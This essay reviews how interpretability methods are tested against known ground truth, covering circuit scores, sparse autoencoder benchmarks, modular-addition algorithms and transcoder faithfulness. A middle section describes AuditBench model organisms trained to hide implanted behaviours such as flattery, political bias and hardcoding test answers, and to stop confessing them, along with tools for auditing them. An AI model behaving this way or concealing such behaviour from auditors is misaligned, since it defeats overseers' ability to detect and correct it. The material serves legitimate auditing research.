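Geng and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual sufficiency test, which replaces all signals from outside a circuit, puts the better of two circuits first. Their main version of the test's score is

score = −average of KL(intact model, circuit)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two assign the same probabilities to every answer and grows as they differ. The replacement signals came from other prompts (resampling), from an average over many prompts, or were simply zero.

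They then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated search methods had found for four tasks in small pretrained language models. They judged a circuit better if it gave the same answer as the intact model more often on 100 separate prompts, always with resampling. For GPT-2's prediction of end years, they counted valid years instead. The table gives the share of pairs in which the score ranked the worse circuit higher. The brackets give the average difference, in percentage points, between the two circuits' answer counts in those pairs.

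| Search method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The paper's headline result, the range of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent in the first column, is weaker evidence than it looks. The differences in brackets are small for a test with 100 prompts, so some of the reversals may be noise. The score and the answer count can also disagree for reasons other than noise. Suppose the intact model gives one answer a probability of 51 per cent and another 49 per cent. A circuit that gives them 49 and 51 per cent has a KL of only 0.0008 but picks the other answer, while one that gives them 90 and 10 per cent picks the same answer with a KL of 0.49. The score ranks the first circuit higher,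 which seems right to me here, but the answer count ranks the second higher.

The InterpBench networks provide a clearer test because the better circuit is usually the one their makers specified. Geng and colleagues swapped some of that circuit's connections for others and compared the edited circuits with the original. Resampling mostly passed this calibration test. The edited circuit scored higher in at most 9.3 per cent of comparisons in any network, and in those cases its answers were almost as good as the original's, within 0.4 percentage points on average. Replacement with zeros failed badly. In one network, the edited circuit scored higher in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, although in those cases its answers matched the intact model's 61 percentage points less often than the original circuit's did.

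Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals can change what the components do. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + s − 5), where x carries the relevant information and s, which comes from elsewhere in the network, is always 5. In the intact network, the unit outputs x. Replacing s with its average or its value on another prompt leaves it at 5, so a circuit that includes x but not s still works. Replacing s with zero makes the unit output zero for any x below 5, and a circuit that bypasses the unit and only roughly tracks the answer can then score higher.

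They tested this explanation on 100 reversed pairs by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, restoring some choice of signals ranked the better circuit first, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 of them, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of signals was enough. But the search could try up to 50 choices per pair, and restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute itself. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily a ranking flips in either direction.

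As their limitations section acknowledges, the comparison shows how well the score predicts behaviour. Only the specified circuits connect it to a known mechanism.

### Sixteen thousand known features

To test sparse autoencoders, researchers need known features rather than a known circuit, and they can do without a network altogether. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations directly. Each one is a sum

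a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive) and b is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active at a time.

The features imitate several complications of real text. A few are common and most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two-thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent can't be active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

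A rough calculation shows why the features are hard to separate. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√768, or 0.036. With 34 features active at a strength of about 4.5, an inactive feature appears to have a strength of roughly √34 × 0.036 × 4.5, or 0.9, from overlap alone. That is far below 4.5, but more than 16,000 features are inactive at any time, so even rare large overlaps produce false detections. A stricter threshold removes these but misses weakly active features.

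Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on 200 million such activations. They matched each learned feature to the closest true one and checked whether the two were active at the same times, using

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Here P (precision) is the share of the learned feature's detections that are correct, and R (recall) is the share of the true feature's appearances that the learned feature detects. The best autoencoders, called Matryoshka autoencoders, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

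The classifiers were trained with labels showing when each feature was active, and no such labels exist for the unknown features of a language model. The autoencoders also had room for only 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number. Training an autoencoder to minimise squared error under that limit tends to make it mix several true features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the limit deliberately, because autoencoders for language models are probably also too narrow, and they consider this mixing part of the problem to solve.

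More worryingly, low reconstruction error, which researchers can measure on any model, is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best of all but were poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features even less well.

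Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders rely on features being directions, which is true of the synthetic data by construction, so a type that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument depends on the synthetic data being easier in other respects too. They acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so their settings could be harder than a real model's in some ways. The benchmark does reproduce patterns already seen in language models, including the Matryoshka type learning good features despite reconstructing poorly, which supports its use as a test.

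Researchers can also use known features to check the scores they rely on when the true features are unknown. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) did this for several scores from SAEBench, the usual test suite for autoencoders trained on language models, and found that two of them should not be used. One, spurious correlation removal, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears after removing the features most associated with that bias. When many features were removed, autoencoders that had found the true features better scored lower. Chanin also tracked autoencoders during training on a real language model, and their scores on the other measure, targeted probe perturbation, got worse as training went on.

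### A language model with visible features

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on simple children's stories and designed it so that its features would be visible. Unlike synthetic activations, its activations come from a network that performs a task. Each of the model's five layers has an MLP with 8,192 neurons, and at each token all but the eight most active are set to zero. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, one per active neuron.

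Such strong sparsity should push each neuron to specialise. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time for neurons in the sparse model and 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

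Korznikov and colleagues then compared a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder on the middle layer. The autoencoder takes the MLP's output and reconstructs it from a few features, while the transcoder predicts that output from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 features and could use eight at a time, as in the MLP. For each true direction, the researchers computed the cosine similarity with the closest learned direction, then averaged the results.

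| Tool | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.465 |

The autoencoder did poorly even though the correct solution was available to it. I estimate that 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would already score about 0.24. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can rebuild the output from directions that happen to be convenient, whereas a transcoder must also correctly identify which inputs activate each feature. The transcoder also did better when both tools used four or 16 features at a time, or chose their active features by a different rule, which is evidence against the explanation that it did better because it has the same form as the MLP.

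A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder did not recover the true directions precisely. Transcoders can also match a layer's outputs through a different mechanism than the layer uses.

The testbed gave some support to Elhage and colleagues' guess that real networks simulate much larger, sparser ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller MLP, and each neuron in the smaller MLP drew on about 150 sparse neurons. Because the experiment imposed this compression, it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces mixed neurons in the same way.

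Researchers know this model's units but not its algorithm, so Korznikov and colleagues had to search for a circuit that explains why it predicts "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They found 11 neurons that preserved 95 per cent of that word's probability when they set every other MLP neuron to zero. Setting neurons to zero is less disruptive here than in the InterpBench networks, because nearly all neurons are already at zero on any given token. Nobody specified the circuit in advance, so there is no known answer to compare it with. A five-layer model of children's stories also has few of the abstract features that researchers hope to find in larger models.

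### Language models with an implanted behaviour

Safety researchers want tools that can find unwanted behaviour in models as large as the ones people use. They test these tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*, based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The makers know the behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it, so a tool can pass the test without describing any mechanism.

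Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as constantly flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes impossible tests by building in the expected answers. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. For the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the second, they used 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, and then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

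Asking the models about the behaviour often drew a confession, which would make the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that drew confessions, rewrote the answers to remove them, and trained the models further. They trained one version only on the rewritten answers and the other with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. Combining the two ways of implanting a behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gives four models for each behaviour.

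The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, prompts generated automatically | 53.2% |
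| Continuing an answer begun by the investigator's side, prompts generated automatically | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, prompts written by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the simpler concealment training. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it slightly.

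These success rates depend on both the tool and the investigator using it. On the model that hardcodes expected answers, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, which were an excellent clue, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the tool that continues raw text, it never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs. A low success rate may therefore mean that the tool found nothing, or that the investigator didn't use the tool or follow up on what it found.

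How the makers implanted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of networks, which learned from documents and had the simpler concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had KTO training. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on this group.

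Continuing raw text with generated prompts worked in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest group. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues a text. The tool then recovers the training material, which would not exist if the behaviour had developed unintentionally.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The activations of model organisms can also reveal the training material. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this using text that has nothing to do with the implanted behaviour. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in a middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

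δⱼ = average of (activation at token j after fine-tuning − activation at token j before)

These averages reflected the topic of the fine-tuning, although they should be close to zero if fine-tuning had affected only text on that topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, a tool that translates activations into words returned "culinary". Minder and colleagues also scaled up the difference and added it back to a model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model with an implanted love of cats replied with something about a cosy cat coffee.

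They tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using GPT-5 as the investigator. A grader scored GPT-5's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A score of 2 roughly means that the description identified the general topic, and a score of 4 or more requires specific details.

| What the investigator had | General topic or better | Specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
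| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its error by encoding "baking" regardless of the text. They tested this on three models by replacing the component of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the original model's component. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal had been hurting their predictions there. The third became slightly worse, but only about as much as when they replaced components along other directions.

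Narrow fine-tuning is itself an extreme case, because all the training examples share one topic. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. A tool that works well on a narrowly trained model organism may therefore be detecting something that ordinary training doesn't produce.

One remedy is to make the fine-tuning less narrow. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary text for every ten documents, the traces weakened considerably. With equal numbers of each, the investigator could on average identify no more than the general topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama-based model, whose traces faded fastest. The traces may therefore have faded partly because the implanted behaviour was weaker.

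### How the making of a model organism affects the result

To separate these effects, a model organism has to show its behaviour equally strongly whichever training method was used. In 2026, researchers trained 54 models with about a billion parameters each, adjusting the training until each behaviour was roughly equally strong across methods. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. Four tools that read or change activations gave widely different results for models with the same behaviour, depending on how it was implanted. The training method that hid one behaviour best was often not the best at hiding another.

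Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not consistently make these behaviours harder to detect. This fits the suspicion that the earlier benefit came partly from weaker learning, though the behaviours and training methods also differed. For the submarine behaviour, models trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than models trained on the original data, for every training method and all three tools compared.

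The same researchers tried a more realistic way to implant a behaviour. They mixed the relevant examples into the data for one of the model's original training stages, instead of fine-tuning the finished model. The examples made up less than 2.5 per cent of the data for that stage. This method requires a model whose developers have published that data. For two of the four tools, these models were generally the hardest or second hardest to interpret for each behaviour. The researchers don't consider the problem solved, and they advise against drawing conclusions from any single model organism.

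AuditBench partly follows this advice by implanting and concealing each behaviour in two ways. But all of its models acquired their behaviours in a separate round of fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make them easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely. Their plain chat investigator doesn't need activations, so its success rate on each group of models is a useful baseline. A tool that reads activations should beat that baseline on the conversation-trained models too, where it can't benefit from a model's habit of reproducing documents.

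## When the simple case matches and the explanation is wrong

An explanation can match a network's behaviour in every case checked and still describe the wrong mechanism. Several mechanisms may give the same answers in those cases, or researchers may have analysed a simplified copy of the network that matches the original only on ordinary data. People who built a network by hand can catch either error by looking at their design, but a network trained on data needs other checks.

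### Two ways to add on a clock face

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. The task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so one can test a network on all of them.

Some of the networks learned to place the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. The network then scores every candidate answer c and picks the one with the highest score.

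The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It gets the point for a + b by multiplying coordinates,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

and scores each c by how close it lies to that point:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

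Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like the cut across a pizza. To find the sum, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs are enough to make an absolute value. The result is approximately

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

On the clock face with k = 1, each number is 30 degrees from the next. To compute 8 + 6, the clock algorithm adds 240 and 180 degrees to get 420, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the angle of 2. The midpoint (x, y) of the two points is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210 degrees, and doubling this also gives 420. The absolute-value approximation gives 0.32 for |x| − |y| and 0.61 for (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. Comparing (0.32, 0.61) with the points on the circle gives a score of 0.69 for 2, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58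 for 1, so the approximation is good enough to pick the right answer.

The exact formulas give these scores for four pairs that add up to 2:

| Pair | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every candidate scores zero. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still produce weak scores. Using several circles with different values of k compensates for this, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely was right 32.8 per cent of the time with a single circle and every time with all six.

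### Telling the clock from the pizza

Both kinds of network answer every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues used two finer measurements to tell them apart.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small movements of each of the two numbers' points, by taking the average cosine between the two responses. A pure pizza network uses only the points' midpoint, so moving either point has the same effect and the average is exactly 1. In the clock formula, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so the responses generally differ.

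Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's score over all pairs (a, b) with a given difference d = a − b, averaged over d and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a pizza network, the difference largely determines the score, so the ratio is low.

| | Network with constant attention | Network with learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
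| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm inferred | Pizza | Clock |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also isolates single circles in the constant-attention network and fits both formulas to all its scores. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Someone who had thought only of the clock might well have accepted 75 per cent as a decent fit with some noise.

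The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. In the constant-attention network, every position gets the same weight, so the ReLU layer does all the nonlinear computation. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that used the pizza algorithm, where learned attention was weak, and those that used the clock algorithm, where it was strong. Wider networks kept using the pizza algorithm up to a larger share of learned attention. The proposed explanation is that attention supplies the multiplication the clock algorithm needs, while wider layers increase what the network can compute with ReLUs.

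However, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circles, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent in those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves their algorithms to future work. So even on this task, the two well-understood algorithms cover a minority of the networks.

### Does the clock exist?

Two later papers dispute the contrast. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines a pizza network and a clock network and argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining the circles leaves only one. For example, units on a circle with k = 15 respond to about every fourth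 number, because 59/15 is about 3.93.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They downloaded a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the hidden units by circle, and plotted each group's input for every pair of numbers. A clock should give a ring, because it has already added the angles. Both networks gave a filled disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The designs with constant and with learned attention were very similar by their measure of where units respond most strongly.

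This is good evidence against a pure clock. It does not show that the clock networks are pizzas, because a network that used only the midpoint would have a gradient symmetricity of 1 rather than 0.33. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed this measure for all 3,481 pairs and every candidate answer, the two attention designs still differed strongly, although some individual networks overlapped. They also report that some units in the learned-attention networks respond partly to the sum itself, as they would if attention did a little of the multiplication.

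I think the disagreement is largely about how coarse a description should be. One account may well cover how both networks combine several circles to give an answer. But when Zhong and colleagues left each network only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Predicting the effect of such an intervention requires the finer description.

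### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Clock and pizza are explanations of different networks, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in more than one way, for instance as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

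They first tested the possible circuits by deleting everything outside each one, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. For each of those 85, they looked for ways to label every unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, from two logical formulas, searching for units that respond to interventions as each formula's intermediate steps should. They found 159 ways to match a formula's steps to units perfectly, including some for each formula.

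The numbers rose steeply with the size of the network.

| Units per hidden layer | Median number of labelled circuits | Median number of perfect placements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement.

The problem is probably less severe for richer tasks than these totals suggest. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a unit's activations do little to constrain its label. Many of the 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, since the network has only six hidden units. Méloux and colleagues did find fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, though the decline stopped at about four gates. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained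 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

### Does it matter which explanation is right?

Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation need not be the only one if it lets people predict and control the network. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison works only if the rival explanations of a network also agree on untested inputs and interventions, which are the ones that worry someone looking for a brittle shortcut.

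Later studies of language models have mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that non-uniqueness persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that structurally different circuits implemented identical functions. If that holds generally, much of the variety is harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the defensible choices an analyst makes and reported that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It focuses on explanations filed as evidence, where another analyst making equally reasonable choices could have filed a different circuit.

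*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) may help explain why results differ. It tested every subset of a small group of neurons in language models answering ordinary questions. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. An audit that focuses on borderline answers would therefore encounter alternative circuits more often.

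### The case for studying small algorithmic tasks

Modular addition and XOR are artificial tasks, but Zhong and colleagues call mathematical tasks useful benchmarks because people already understand them. This helps in practice, though understanding a task doesn't guarantee that we understand the network trained on it. Nobody can write a formula for the next word of a news article, but for modular addition, the clock and pizza formulas predict a number for every pair of inputs and every candidate answer, so a researcher can measure how badly the wrong formula fits.

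Small networks also take little compute to retrain, so researchers can check whether a mechanism is typical. When a later group doubted the clock explanation, it could download the same networks and test them with new tools. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add a reason that concerns larger models. Many researchers hope that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If small networks learned unrelated algorithms for the same task, a language model might have many unrelated circuits for each of its abilities, and researchers would have little hope of finding common patterns.

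Small tasks are better at refuting general claims than at supporting them. A single XOR network is enough to show that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests, but it can't show how often this happens in a model with billions of parameters. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale should show why, which seems reasonable.

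### A simplified copy that fails on new data

Researchers often study a network's mechanism through a simplified copy of the network, even when only one mechanism fits the training data. They keep the few directions in which the network's activations vary most, or sort the activations into a few clusters, and interpret what remains. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran such copies as working models and compared them with the original networks on unfamiliar data in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024).

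The faulty network for finding the larger of two numbers outputs 715 instead of 1,000 at a = 1,000. The unit that causes this error is inactive on all the training data, so a simplification based on those data would drop it without any loss of accuracy on them. The simplified copy would output the correct 1,000, and an analyst who trusted it would wrongly expect the original network to do the same.

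Friedman and colleagues first experimented with nested brackets of 20 types. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and a model can find the right partner by looking back for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. The two-layer transformers appeared to do roughly this, with the first layer computing the depth and the second finding the bracket.

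The training texts had brackets nested at most ten deep. The transformers were perfect on new texts whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting.

The second layer's attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for the earlier one, the key. Both lists have 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues found the main directions of variation in 1,000 training sequences and made a simplified copy of the model by projecting the queries and keys onto the first few. With four dimensions, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly perfect. Clustering had the same effect. A copy with eight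 dimensions did badly at some depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, which the original handled well.

A likely reason is that the strongest directions recorded only coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. That is often enough to find the right bracket in a short, familiar text. In a harder text, the copy can confuse depths that are two levels apart. The original had finer information in weaker directions, which the simplification removed.

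A simplified copy can also be more accurate than the original network. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention weights with a single weight of 1 on the highest-scoring position, as in a saturated network. The copy matched the original closely on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes made mistakes there because it spread too much attention over other positions, even though it gave the right bracket its highest score. Someone who studied only the saturated copy would have missed the cause of those mistakes.

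### Code, and cases without a gap

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original, using only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages.

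The gap was largest where a model had to use earlier text precisely, for example to close a bracket or repeat a variable's name. It was smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which depend more on nearby characters. One head behaved like an induction head, and reducing it from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on an unfamiliar language. Its copying apparently needed more dimensions in unfamiliar code than expected from the Java data.

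Not every change of data produced a gap. The simplified code models did about as well on Java functions with deeper nesting as on ordinary ones, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues to which bracket comes next. There was also no visible gap when models had to combine "jump", a verb they had seen only alone in training, with familiar instructions. An earlier study found that models that succeed at this represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification that preserves those verbs would preserve "jump" too. The gap was small but consistent on longer instructions.

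Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified single components. Simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors, or the errors could partly cancel. The experiments show that agreement on training-like data is not enough, but they give little idea of how large the gaps would be in a current language model.

The same problem arises in studying biological networks. Friedman and colleagues mention that neuroscientists long studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Using more natural images, neuroscientists later found that some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which tests with bars alone could not have shown.

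### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder replaces a layer instead of trimming it. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism even though the right one is available. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence, but the central example is simple enough to check by hand.

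The true layer takes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are zero at any time, and the others lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer finds the two ReLUs for each input without difficulty. Now suppose that one data point keeps recurring in the transcoder's training data:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The faithful solution needs three active features for p, one for each 1. But training also penalises the transcoder for having many active features, and it can handle p with a single one:

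p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1 at p, so the feature outputs exactly p. It stays off unless the three inputs add up to more than 2, which rarely happens for inputs other than p. If p makes up 5 per cent of the training data, replacing three active features with one reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1. The true layer does not treat p specially.

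The ordinary features for these three inputs must now stay off at p, or the output would be too large. In Olah's trained transcoder they had rotated to do so. A hand-made version is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and likewise for the other two. Ignoring negative inputs, this transcoder compares with the true layer as follows:

| First three inputs | True layer | Memorising transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
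| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

The transcoder is right on the repeated point and on typical sparse inputs, which make up nearly all of its training data. Its errors occur on inputs that are rare in that data.

Olah found that memorisation depended on how often the point recurs multiplied by how strongly training rewards sparsity. Frequent repetition and a strong reward for sparsity are both plausible in practice, because text collections contain many repeated passages and sparsity makes transcoders readable. A language model may also have memorised a repeated passage itself, in which case a memorising feature would be faithful. We can't tell from the feature's existence whether the memorising happened in the model or in the transcoder.

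### Matching the slopes

The third row of the table suggests a remedy. Although the two layers agree at p, they respond differently when one input changes. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with an entry for how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. For the first three inputs at p, it is

| | True layer | Memorising transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
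| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training error. In this example it is 6, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Calculating the whole Jacobian for a large layer would be very expensive, so the method picks a random direction v and compares only how the two layers respond to a small step in that direction:

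penalty = average over v of ‖J v − J′ v‖²

where J and J′ are the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three inputs remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder can lower the penalty without learning the mechanism by using features with large weights and very negative constants. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they have steep slopes. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active features helps considerably.

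The other difficulty is superposition. If a layer spreads one feature over ten units that also represent other features, its Jacobian contains one strong response for the active feature and perhaps nine weak ones, by-products of that sharing. Copying those by-products would make the transcoder harder to read and no more informative. Olah therefore recommends pushing the Jacobians closer together without expecting a perfect match, which leaves open how much mismatch is acceptable. We can't use the toy model to find out, because its layer has no superposition.

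### Two steps that become one

An ordinary transcoder must reproduce the output of every layer in turn, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's. Cross-layer transcoders relax this limit by letting a feature that reads the input of one layer contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers introduced them because a model may build up the same feature over several layers, and a single feature is easier to follow than a near-copy in each layer. But this design also lets a transcoder skip a step that the model takes.

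A group of researchers demonstrated this with a hand-built network for "(a XOR b) and (c XOR d)", where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. Each XOR that holds contributes 1 to the sum, so i is 1 only if both hold.

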